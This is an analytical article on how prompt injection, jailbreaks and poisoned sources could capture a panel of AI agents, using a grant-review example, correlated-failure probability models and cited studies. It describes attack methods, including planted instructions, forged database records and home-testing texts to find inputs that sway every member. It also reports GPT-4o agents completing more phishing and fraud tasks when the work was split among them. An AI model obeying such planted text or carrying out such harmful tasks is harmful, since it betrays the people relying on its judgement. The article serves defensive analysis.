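# Transferable adversarial inputs as a single point of failure for panels of AI agents

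## How a panel of AI agents reaches a decision, and how text can subvert it

A panel of AI agents is a group of AI programs that judge the same case, and a rule that combines their outputs into one decision. When one member gets a case wrong, the others can outvote it. This protection depends on the members making mistakes on different cases. An adversarial input is text, an image or other input designed to make an AI model produce a wrong or forbidden output. Some adversarial inputs transfer, meaning that an attack found on one model also works on another. If one adversarial text sways every member of a panel, the panel has a single point of failure, and adding members does not fix it.

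### What a panel consists of

Each agent is a base model, meaning a trained language model, with a role, instructions and often tools, memory or documents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, lists the usual additions as software that carries out actions, software that feeds observations back to the model, interfaces to other programs, and some way of keeping context from one step to the next. The language model itself is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Further training usually teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Any number of agents can run on one base model. An agent told to check a budget and an agent told to check a project's ethics may be the same trained network with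 different instructions at the start of its input.

Suppose a foundation lets five AI agents decide its small research grants. Each agent assesses one aspect of the application: scientific merit, feasibility, budget, ethics or the applicant's record. Each reads the whole application and can retrieve documents from a shared database of publications and past grants. Software joins the foundation's instructions, the application and the retrieved documents into a single text, which the base model processes as one sequence. The applicant, who has a stake in the result, has therefore written a good part of what every agent reads.

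The foundation still has to choose how to combine five outputs into one decision. With separate votes, no member sees what the others think, and three votes out of five fund the project. With averaged scores, each member gives a mark out of ten, and the foundation funds any project that averages at least seven. Both methods can correct one member's mistake, as Reid and colleagues point out, but a single member can shift the result more when scores are averaged. Suppose a weak application would normally get five from every member. If an attacker pushes two members up to ten, the average rises to seven and the project is funded, whereas two votes out of five would not have been enough.

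The foundation could instead have the members debate before they vote. A member that has spotted a flaw could then tell the rest, but one that has been fooled could also spread its error. Or the foundation could give the five opinions to another agent, a final judge that decides alone. If that judge also reads the application, an attacker who can sway it may not need to sway the other five. If it reads only the opinions, they can still contain hostile content. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) calls instructions that spread between agents in a system this way "prompt infection".

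### Texts that give orders and texts that supply false facts

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its training or instructions forbid. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) defines the term slightly more narrowly, covering only attempts to get past a model's built-in safety measures. In the grant case, an applicant might propose a dangerous experiment that the base model would normally refuse to help with, but word the proposal so that the agents appraise it like any other project.

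In prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in material that an agent was only meant to read. Here the application contains, among the methods and costings, a passage telling the reviewing agent to vote for funding. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls this the indirect form; in the direct form, the user types the instructions to the model. A planted passage can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, because "jailbreak" refers to the rule that the input breaks and "prompt injection" to the place where the attacker put it.

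Prompt injection works, when it does, because the model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes the available defences (detecting injected orders, training models to prioritise real instructions, marking which text is data) as attempts to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. The centre prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", a system with authority that someone without authority can induce to use it on their behalf. On a panel, that authority is the agent's vote, which an applicant could induce it to cast in their favour.

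A poisoned source is a document, memory, database or training set into which an attacker has put false or hostile content. That content may include injected instructions, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the applicant inserts into the foundation's database a forged notice that an earlier finding of misconduct was a clerical error. As the foundation instructed, all five agents look up the record, find it in good order and vote accordingly. A filter that looks for commands hidden in data would miss the notice because it contains none, and a careful member would check the applicant's claims against the same corrupted database.

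Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tried both kinds of text on two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They planted forged records alongside the genuine one in a store of files, then asked questions about invented stories, so the models could not have known the answers beforehand. An explicit instruction addressed to automated readers failed everywhere they tried it. Forged records often succeeded, even though most carried two visible signs of forgery, and their success rate depended heavily on which model read the files. Because this workshop paper tested only one form of injected instruction, it is weak evidence that injection has stopped working in general. It is better evidence that resisting injected instructions does not make a model resistant to false facts.

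### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report how well an attack works as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives that as the typical definition and adds that usage varies between studies. It varies a good deal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published rates commonly have goals rather than attempts in the denominator, and that a goal may count as met if any one of many attempts at it succeeded. They took apart a comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The method with 89% had 392 responses to choose from for each goal; the other had one. For a request that succeeds on 1% of independent tries, the chance of at least one success in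 392 is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

Simply repeating a request can therefore look like a powerful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests with no jailbreak added to Llama 2 7B Chat, a long-superseded model. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting, so no single figure describes GPT-4o, another superseded model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites tests in which the rate was 12% when GPT-4o worked as a chatbot, 74% when it ran a web browser as an agent and the testers simply asked, and 100% when they pooled several attacks.

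The success of attacks on a panel can be measured per reading or per panel decision. Suppose the foundation receives 100 hostile applications, none of which would win an honest vote. The five members make 500 readings in total, and in 60 of them the member votes the way the attacker wants, so the attack success rate per reading is 12%. An attacker captures a decision when the panel decides the way the attacker wants, which here takes three votes. If the 60 votes are spread across 60 applications, the attackers capture no decisions. If they are concentrated on 20 applications, with three votes each, the attackers capture 20. The rate per reading is the same in both cases, but they differ in joint failure, which is the failure of two or more members on the same input.

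The number of times an applicant can test an attack also matters. An applicant who can run the panel's base model at home can try hundreds of versions and submit the one that worked most reliably. The success rate for a single try can therefore understate the risk, even though it is the natural figure for the foundation to look at when an applicant may get only one submission a year.

### The argument in four premises

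The case against relying on a panel can now be put as an argument.

1. The hostile text reaches enough members.
2. What sways one member sways the others.
3. The combining rule turns those failures into the decision the attacker wants.
4. Nothing outside the panel catches it.

If a text meets all four conditions, it captures the panel. A foundation can block that route by making any one of the conditions false.

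Most published warnings concern shared weakness (premise 2), an idea older than language models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, trace it to Geer and colleagues, who wrote in 2003 about networks in which every computer runs the same software and one exploit can compromise them all. They also cite Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) on "algorithmic monoculture", where many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm and can end up worse off together even though it is the better choice for each of them alone. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, applied the idea to agents. Few organisations can afford to build leading models, so many agents will probably run on a handful of similar ones and inherit the same security flaws. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent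 Systems* (2026), organisations also often reuse one model across many agents for cost and consistency, so a hidden trigger planted in that model during training affects every agent that uses it.

Reid and colleagues named the panel version "monoculture collapse". They illustrate it with a hypothetical bank whose fraud detection system has five specialised agents, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a turn of phrase that the base model misclassifies, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. *Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer from Gradient Institute, acknowledges that the danger was largely theoretical in mid-2025. It cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Nobody was attacking those models, so their shared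 mistakes make a shared vulnerability to attack more plausible but don't measure it.

The same caution applies to *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which describes an actual panel of AI reviewers checking AI-written code. The multi-agent system cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But once the reviewers had passed a piece of code, they kept missing flaws that the code-writing agent reintroduced in later rounds, and many of these blind spots recurred across different models. A panel can evidently reduce ordinary errors and still miss flaws that an attacker could look for. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the more general point that layered security checks protect a system only to the extent that they are unlikely to fail in the same place at the same time.

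Much of the wider literature on multi-agent security concerns risks that arise when agents interact. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems, they mean agents that, for example, collude or pass an attack along. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) likewise locates the new dangers in coordination and delegation. The argument above doesn't require any interaction. Reid and colleagues make the same distinction between conformity bias, in which agents talk each other into an error while the system runs, and monoculture, which is already present in the system's specification. Secret ballots deal with conformity bias but don't affect monoculture.

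Premise 2 would be false of a panel whose members have different weaknesses. The obvious way to build such a panel is to run its members on different base models. This may work, but models from different suppliers may still share weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues stress how much apparently distinct models have in common, including training data and the practice of distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. They propose measuring a set of models by the smallest number of distinct attacks needed to break a chosen share of the set. Even a count of two or three would give the grant panel little protection if the applicant could fit all the attacks into one application without their interfering with each other.

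The other premises depend more on the foundation's arrangements. If funding requires three votes out of five, premise 1 fails when the budget agent sees only figures, the ethics agent sees only a standard form, and the agent checking the applicant's record sees only a name. A hostile passage in the project description then reaches only the two agents judging merit and feasibility. A poisoned entry in the shared database bypasses this division if enough members consult it.

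Premise 3 depends on how many votes an application would get without an attack. If two members would already vote to fund it, the attacker needs only one more. The foundation could require unanimity, but that would make applications easier to block. When funding requires *k* of *n* votes, *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it, so under unanimity one member is enough. An attacker who wanted a rival's application rejected, and had planted something damaging in the database, would then need to sway only one member.

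The remaining safeguards are checks from outside the panel. The Gradient Institute recommends human review, rule-based checks and AI judges with a really different training history. For example, a grants officer can telephone the university named in an application, a check that does not depend on any base model. It matters when the officer gets involved. Many organisations would naturally send a person only the split decisions and let the unanimous ones through, so no human would read a text that sways all five members. The institute's researchers warn that unanimity may itself be a sign of trouble, especially on an unusual or ambiguous case.

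## When one input is enough to capture a panel

Five reviewers can all misread the same application without an attack, but these shared errors occur only as often as the applications that cause them arrive. In a capture, the attacker chooses the application. Suppose one wording in 100,000 sways all five members of the grant panel. If the foundation receives 1,000 weak applications a year, it will receive such a wording by chance about once a century. An applicant who has a copy of the panel and a program that rewrites text can search for one, which will take about 100,000 tries on average.

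Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make this distinction for financial institutions whose AI agents share a base model. An attacker chooses when and how the agents fail, whereas an accident, such as a faulty update, leaves both to chance. Their model also gives a reason to expect attacks on widely shared base models. Finding an attack may take the same effort however many agents use the base model, while the attacker's gain grows with their number. If fifty foundations license the same panel, one search could produce an attack that works against all fifty. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

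A panel's record on ordinary applications is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone can capture it. That depends on what share of the attacker's texts work and how many the attacker can try.

### If the members fail independently

Suppose an application is so weak that all five members would reject it if it contained no attack text. The applicant has a large pool of attack texts, each member falls for 10% of them, and funding requires three votes. Assume first that the failures are independent, so a text that sways the budget agent is no more or less likely to sway the ethics agent.

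Write *p* for the share of texts that sway any one member. The chance that a random text sways three particular members and leaves the other two unmoved is p³(1 − p)², and there are ten ways to choose the three. There are five ways to choose four members and one way to choose all five, so the chance of capture is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

With p = 0.1 this comes to 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856, or 0.86% of texts. For a panel of *n* members in which *k* votes decide, the general formula is the sum of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*.

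The panel is about twelve times as hard to capture as a single member, and a larger panel would be harder still. With eleven members and six votes needed, the chance of capture is 0.03%. This is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that if voters are independent and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, larger juries are right more often, and their reliability approaches certainty as they grow.

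Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a similar guarantee for models under attack. Suppose each of *k* models fails on at most a share *p* of the attacked inputs, with *p* below one half, and the failures are independent. Then the majority fails with a probability of at most

[2√(p(1 − p))]ᵏ.

For p = 0.1 the bracket equals 0.6, so each added model cuts the bound by 40%. With five models the bound is 7.8%, far above the exact value of 0.86%, but with 21 models it is about 0.002%.

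The theorem allows for an attacker who alters each input to fool the models, but it assumes that the original inputs are drawn at random and that the models fail on them independently. An applicant who writes the whole application and keeps only the wordings that fool several models together breaks both assumptions. Hsu and colleagues reply that attacking many different models at once takes a lot of computing, and that an attack that works on all of them may not exist. If no such attack exists, more computing won't help the attacker. But their evidence comes mainly from decision trees and doesn't settle the question for language models.

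### When the failures are correlated

Start with two members, which fall for shares p₁ and p₂ of the texts. If their failures are independent, they fail together on a share p₁p₂. Any excess over that is the covariance of the failures, and dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives their correlation *r*. Rearranged,

joint failure = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

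This identity holds for any two members. If each falls for 10% of texts, both fall for the same text 1% of the time when their correlation r is 0, 2.8% when r = 0.2, 5.5% when r = 0.5 and 10% when r = 1. If two members are equally weak, a text that sways one will also sway the other with probability p + r(1 − p). For p = 10%, this transfer rate is 28% when r = 0.2 and 55% when r = 0.5.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply the identity to safeguards stacked around a language model, and stress that both must be tested on the same input. A tester who breaks the budget agent with one text and the ethics agent with another has shown that both are weak, but not that any single text sways both. They also note that *r* cannot reach 1 unless the two fail equally often. If one member falls for 10% of texts and another for 30%, the correlation is at most about 0.51,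 even when every text that sways the stronger member also sways the weaker one, so a moderate correlation doesn't rule out complete overlap.

For five members the identity is not enough, because it covers only pairs. A common way to fill the gap is the beta-binomial model. Each text has a strength *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it sways any given member. Once *s* is fixed, the members respond independently. They still fail together more often than independence would predict, because some texts are strong and others weak. If the strengths follow a beta distribution with average *p*, the chance that a text sways exactly *j* of the five members is

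C(5, j) × B(j + a, 5 − j + b) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, a = p(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − p)(1 − r)/r. At a correlation of 0.2, for example, a = 0.4 and b = 3.6. The table gives the results for p = 0.1. The first and last rows are the limiting cases, in which all texts are equally strong or every text sways either everyone or no one.

| Correlation between members | Texts that sway at least three | Texts that sway all five | Texts that sway at least one |
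|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.86% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 0.30% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.2 makes capture by majority between five and six times as likely as it would be if the members were independent. At 0.5, a panel of five is hardly better than a single member. These figures assume that the members are equally weak and equally correlated, that they vote without talking to each other, and that all five would have rejected the application without the attack. Later sections take up the empirical question of what correlations real attacks produce.

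The figures also depend on the choice of model. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) uses an older model from the study of elections, in which an "opinion leader" influences the voters. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². On the grant panel, the leader could represent a reaction to the text that all members inherit from a shared base model. With the same 10% and the same correlations of 0.2 and 0.5, this model predicts that 5.2% and 8.8% of texts, respectively, would capture the panel, close to the beta-binomial figures.

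Other patterns of failure can differ much more from the table. Suppose a panel faces 3,000 attack texts. A hundred of them sway exactly three members, ten for each possible trio. Another 1,200 sway exactly one member, 240 for each, and the rest sway nobody. Each member falls for 300 texts, or 10%, and each pair falls together for 30, or 1%. That is the rate independence predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet 100 texts, or 3.3%, capture the panel, almost four times the figure for independent members. The pairwise correlations could also be zero with no capturing texts at all, if no text swayed more than two members. To measure its exposure, a foundation should therefore run the same texts past the whole panel and count the captures, because testing the members in pairs can miss them.

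### Majority, unanimity and veto

The foundation could require all five votes for funding. If failures are independent, an attacker would succeed with only one text in 100,000. But correlation weakens this rule the most. At a correlation of 0.2, the share of texts that succeed rises roughly 300-fold, to 0.30%, and at 0.5 it reaches 2.4%.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how often *k* trained classifiers all get the same case wrong. If developers train each classifier on independent data and each errs on a given case with probability *q*, all of them err with probability qᵏ. When the classifiers share one dataset, the result depends on the source of the error. Some errors come from the randomness of training, and retraining with fresh randomness can produce a model that gets the case right. Other errors come from the data. If the dataset contains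 no examples of some rare kind of case, every model trained on it may fail there.

These probabilities apply to a case fixed before the models are trained, but an attacker picks the case afterwards. Even if five models have independent training data and q = 0.1, we would expect all five to fail on about ten of a million candidate inputs.

A unanimity rule gives every member a veto, which a rival can exploit to block a good application. Suppose the panel has five members, and 10% of the rival's texts turn any given member against the application. If the members fail independently, 41% of the texts will block it. Correlation lowers this share, because when members fail on the same texts, more of the other texts sway nobody. If all five members were identical, only 10% of the texts would block the application. Making the members more different from one another therefore makes it harder to win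 funding by fraud but, under a unanimity rule, easier to sabotage someone else's application.

Requiring four votes out of five is a compromise. If the agents fail independently, 0.05% of texts can then win funding for a bad application, and 8.1% can sink a good one. Under simple majority, each attack succeeds with 0.86% of texts. The best rule depends on whether undeserved grants or undeserved rejections would harm the foundation more. If wrongly rejected applicants can easily appeal, the foundation may well prefer the stricter rule.

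All of this assumes a unanimous honest vote. If two members already support a borderline application, 27% of texts will give it a majority when the members fail independently.

### How many attempts an attacker needs

If a share *c* of texts capture the panel and each attempt is a fresh random draw, an attacker needs 1/c attempts on average. For the five-member panel under majority rule, that is about 117 attempts if members fail independently, 21 if their failures have a correlation of 0.2, 12 at 0.5 and 10 if the members are identical. The chance of at least one capture in *m* attempts is 1 − (1 − c)ᵐ, so for 20 attempts it is 16% with independent failures, 63% at a correlation of 0.2 and 83% at 0.5.

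In practice, an attacker's attempts are seldom independent of each other. An attacker who sees the panel members' scores can keep whatever raised them, and will probably need fewer tries than if each attempt were independent. One who sees only a rejection letter and resubmits the same idea in slightly different words may need many more.

The foundation would presumably notice an applicant who submitted 117 versions of one proposal. But suppose the applicant can run one member's base model at home and submits only texts that already sway it. In the beta-binomial model, a text that passes this test captures the panel with probability 5% if failures are independent, 33% at a correlation of 0.2 and 66% at 0.5. The average number of submissions needed falls to about 19, 3 and 1.5 respectively. The applicant must still try about ten texts at home for each one that passes, but the foundation never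 sees those. Limiting each applicant to one submission a year would be a strong defence if failures were independent, but a weak one at a correlation of 0.5.

This calculation assumes that the texts that pass the home test are a random sample of those that sway the first model. An attacker who refines a text against that model may exploit its peculiarities, and the text may then transfer less well to other models.

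### Whether a larger panel would help

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why adding members to a panel, as Condorcet's theorem suggests, has limits. Even under a secret ballot, voters share causes of error, such as a convincing liar whom every juror hears. A very large group then goes wrong whenever the evidence before it misleads most of its members.

In the beta-binomial model, the misleading facts are texts with a strength above one half. They make up 2.3% of the pool at a correlation of 0.2 and 7.7% at 0.5. Adding members to the panel of five therefore lowers the share of texts that capture it only from 4.8% towards 2.3% at the lower correlation, and from 8.4% towards 7.7% at the higher one. Hsu and colleagues also prove a bound for correlated models, which is weaker still. When the correlation is 0.2 and each member fails on 10% of inputs, the bound never falls below about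 10%, so we cannot use it to show that any panel, however large, beats a single member.

Once an attacker has found a strong text, adding members makes the panel easier to capture. Suppose a text sways each member with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. It captures a panel of five 84% of the time and a panel of 21 about 97% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, because each member is more likely to be wrong than right on this text, and the majority is therefore more likely to be wrong as the panel grows.

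Larger panels do worse under the opinion-leader model. At a correlation of 0.5, capture rises from 8.5% of texts with three members to 8.8% with five, and approaches 10% as the panel grows, because the majority in a large enough panel follows the leader. Large groups are still sure to get the right answer under Karge's condition that the correlation stay below Δ²/(1 + Δ)², where Δ is the margin by which voters, left to themselves, favour the right answer over the wrong one. The grant panel's members reject the bad application on 90% of texts and fund it on 10%, so Δ is 0.8 and the limit is just under 0.2. Kaniovski (2008) likewise proved, for juries of equally competent members, that enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less reliable up to a certain size, after which further members help.

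The foundation can check its voting records for signs that panel members' errors are dependent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a panel of independent advisers should split, with at least two votes on each side. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time would split on about 61% of questions, although the majority would almost never be wrong. If a real panel splits much less often than predicted, and easy questions or unequal accuracy don't explain the difference, its members are probably making the same mistakes. Even if records from ordinary cases show no such dependence, an attacker could still write a text that misleads the whole panel.

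Some theorems about dependent voters are more encouraging. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule leads a very large group to the right answer despite considerable correlation, provided that the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. A country's voters might meet that condition if each is influenced mainly by a small circle of others. A panel that grows by adding agents on the same base model probably won't meet it, because each new agent has as much in common with the existing agents as they have with each other.

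## Agents built on the same base model

An attack that works on one agent does not always work on every other agent with the same base model, even an exact copy, so premise 2 is false if taken literally. If it were true, every correlation between members would be 1, and five members would protect the foundation no better than one. How close the premise comes to being true depends on what else the members share: their instructions, any further training, and the part of the work that each one sees.

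### Identical copies

All five members can run on the same model, with the same instructions, and still disagree about the same application. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely option. At zero it always picks the most likely one, so the five members will almost always give the same answer, and the foundation in effect counts one vote five times.

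At a sampling temperature above zero, each text has a certain chance of swaying any one copy, and copies that don't communicate respond independently. That chance is the "strength" in the previous section's beta-binomial model. For identical copies, the open question is how strong an attacker's texts are, which researchers can measure by running each text more than once.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful prompt injections from a public competition, including on the model each had originally beaten. Many failed on that same model. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack, and the rate was similar for some much more vulnerable models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

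Running a text again on the same model is the same as showing it to a second copy, so a rerun rate is also a transfer rate between copies. The previous section gave the transfer rate between equally weak members as p + r(1 − p). For a robust model *p* is tiny (Claude Opus 4.5 fell for 0.5% of attempts), so a rerun rate of 50% implies a correlation *r* of about 0.5. This estimate is rough because only 44 of the attacks came from Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers capped the number they took from each scenario. Some contestants may also have repeated a text until it happened to work, which would lower the rerun rate.

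The effect on a panel depends on how the strengths are distributed. If they follow a beta distribution with that average and correlation, every strength from 0 to 1 is about equally common among texts that have worked once. One of these texts, picked at random, wins a majority of five copies 50% of the time and sways all five 17% of the time. But an applicant who can run the model at home can test each of these texts ten more times and keep only those that work every time. About one in eleven will pass, and a text that passes wins a majority 98% of the time and sways all five copies 69% of the time.

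The search helps only if some texts work much more reliably than others. If every text that had worked once had a strength of 50%, rerunning them would find none better, and a text would sway all five copies only 3% of the time. One rerun of each attack can't distinguish these cases, and Dziemian and colleagues say repeated runs would be better.

Raising the temperature seems to add little useful variety. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) varied the temperature of a three-agent panel from 0 to 1. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points on either of two datasets, though Ji ran each setting only once.

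### One model in different roles

The grant panel's members have different instructions, unlike exact copies, but they share every network parameter and read the same application.

Ji's panel had the same design. Three agents running on GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a body of evidence supported a claim. Ji told one to act as a skeptic and look for contradictions and gaps, one to act as an advocate for the claim, and one to check it as an expert in the field. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, depending on the dataset and the pair of roles. It was between 0.67 and 0.93 for the advocate and the expert, so using both added little over using one. The skeptic's errors differed noticeably from the others' on two of the datasets.

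Ji then tested whether better instructions would help. Of 120 test claims, the panel got 49 wrong under every set of instructions tried, though some of those may be mislabeled in the dataset. The most successful change, rewriting the skeptic's role, raised accuracy by nearly six points, and by five in a repeat. The first gain was not statistically significant once Ji accounted for having tested seven alternatives.

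These are ordinary errors reported in a single-author preprint, and an attack might produce larger differences between roles. A passage that makes the budget look good may have no effect on an agent that assesses only ethics. But an applicant can address every role in one application. In the competition, one family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios, which gave agents different tasks and instructions. Those successes were spread over nine models, so they don't show that the text would work on any one model in all 21 scenarios, but they suggest that giving agents different jobs is weak protection by itself.

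If the foundation wants its roles to add protection, Ji's results slightly favour telling one member to look for reasons to reject over giving each member a different subject. But a rival may find such a member easier to turn against a good application.

### Fine-tuned descendants

A supplier might sell the foundation five specialist reviewers, each made by further training the same openly released model on a specialty such as budgets or ethics cases. This fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so no two reviewers are identical, but an attacker can still download the original model.

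Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer from a model to fine-tuned versions of it. They fine-tuned each of eight open models on five datasets, including coding and mathematics, and then searched for jailbreaks using only the original models. Jailbreaks transferred better to a fine-tuned model when they were found on its original than when they were found on an unrelated model.

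When the researchers ran a standard automated search on the original models, between 9% and 40% of prompts worked on both the original and a fine-tuned version. The figure varied by original model and is averaged over each one's five fine-tuned versions. With direct access to the fine-tuned versions, the same search succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. For each family of models, working from the original was therefore between a third and a little over half as effective as direct access. A method the researchers designed for attacking fine-tuned versions by working from the original reached 63% to 89%.

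These rates are calculated over all the prompts, including those that failed on the original. A jailbreak that worked on the original is therefore more likely to carry over than these rates suggest. But an average over five versions doesn't show how often one prompt broke several of them at once, which is what a panel's owner most needs to know.

The eight models are small and long outdated, and the tests measured compliance with harmful requests, not votes on a case. The fine-tuning in these tests taught ordinary skills, so a supplier who trained the five reviewers specifically to resist attacks might do better. Keeping the original model private would also help, because this kind of search needs a copy of it. An attacker could still pay to use the model and look for a text that works by trial and error.

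### One model in different arrangements

Agents on the same base model can also respond differently depending on how the system divides the work among them. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 harmful tasks to carry out in a web browser, such as phishing and fraud. A single agent refused 75% of them at the planning stage and completed 10%. The researchers then split the work among five GPT-4o agents. One planned the work and passed instructions to four specialists, one each for clicking, filling in forms, scrolling and moving between pages. Refusals at the planning stage fell to 45%, and the system completed 31% of the tasks.

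The specialists complied because each saw only the planner's latest instruction and not the original request, so they had little chance of recognising the harm. This doesn't explain why the planner, which saw the whole request, refused less often than an agent working alone.

The researchers repeated the test with 160 coding tasks and 44 tasks on a desktop computer, and with other arrangements of agents. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, agents delegate to one another without a planner. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

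| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Planner and one other agent | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Planner and four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

No arrangement was safest in all three settings. A planner with four specialists was the riskiest of these arrangements for browsing but much safer than a chain for coding. Hagag and colleagues had expected the effects at least to point in the same direction across settings, and they say they have no theory that would predict them. The number of specialists doesn't explain the pattern either. GPT-4o completed 38% of the browser tasks with two specialists and 27% with three, though with 100 tasks part of that difference could be chance.

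Newer models were far less sensitive to the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser tasks in any arrangement and almost none of the coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of the browser tasks. GPT-5.4 completed more of the desktop tasks, 11.4% alone and 15.9% with a planner and one other agent, but that is a difference of two tasks out of 44. The jump from 10% to 31% is therefore better evidence of how an arrangement can affect a model with weaker safety training than of how current systems behave.

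In the study, a malicious user also made the requests directly, so it did not test prompt injection or poisoned sources. Its agents each did part of a job, whereas the grant panel's members vote on the same case. But the study does show that agents with identical parameters can respond differently when they see different parts of the same material. The foundation therefore can't infer its panel's resistance from a supplier's tests of the base model alone. An applicant who tests a text on that model can't be sure how the panel will respond either, which gives the foundation some protection as long as the panel's arrangement stays private.

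The results also suggest a drawback to dividing up the application so that a hostile passage reaches fewer members. A member that sees only the budget can't notice that the equipment listed there makes no sense for the project described elsewhere. The foundation could give the whole application to one non-voting member whose only task is to raise an alarm.

### How interaction makes agents more alike

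Panel members that begin with different views may converge once they see each other's opinions. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* measured this by having agents with the same base model but different personas score the same case over five rounds. After each round, the agents received the others' opinions or a summary of them. In most settings, the variance of their scores fell to about half its initial level or less. The average score drifted towards one end of the scale, in some cases by half a point. It also settled quickly, with the last change between rounds less than about a fifth of the first.

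In the task most like the grant panel's, three reviewer agents assessed 1,950 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A fourth agent summarised their discussion, and a fifth replied for the author. The gap in average score between research areas widened from round to round, and the models tended to favour and penalise the same areas. If a foundation funds several fields, its panel could be more biased after discussion than the panel's members were before it.

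In a hiring task, the researchers gave one of four evaluators biased instructions for two rounds. The others picked up the bias and kept it after the researchers removed those instructions. An attacker whose text sways one member early might similarly win votes from members that the text alone would not have swayed. This evidence is indirect because the bias came from an agent's instructions, not from a résumé.

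Different random seeds changed individual scores but not these patterns, which also appeared in panels that mixed models. The study covers only opinions given as numerical scores that software or another agent collects and passes on, so less structured discussions may go differently.

Panel members should converge when one of them points out a real flaw, so agreement after discussion isn't always a fault. In Ji's panel, second-round arguments typically stayed close in meaning to what the agents had already written. Yet on one dataset, agents that could see the earlier discussion were 83.6% accurate, compared with 78.8% for agents that couldn't.

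The foundation can keep some of the benefit of discussion by recording each member's vote before the discussion begins. If the first votes were split but the final vote is unanimous, a grants officer can read what the dissenters wrote before they changed their minds.

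## How often an attack on one model works on another

The foundation could run the panel's five members on base models from five suppliers. A hostile passage would then have to manipulate at least three different models to control the panel's decision. How hard that is depends on how often attacks transfer from one model to another.

Transfer is easy to confuse with universality, which means that one text works for many tasks. A passage that gets a single model to approve budgets, ethics forms and project plans is universal, but it threatens other models only if it also transfers. A passage can also transfer without being universal, for example if it misleads five models about one budget. An applicant who wants to win one grant from a panel of different models needs a passage that transfers. Universality helps if the panel members have different tasks, or if the applicant wants to reuse the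 passage next year.

### Early claims and failed repetitions

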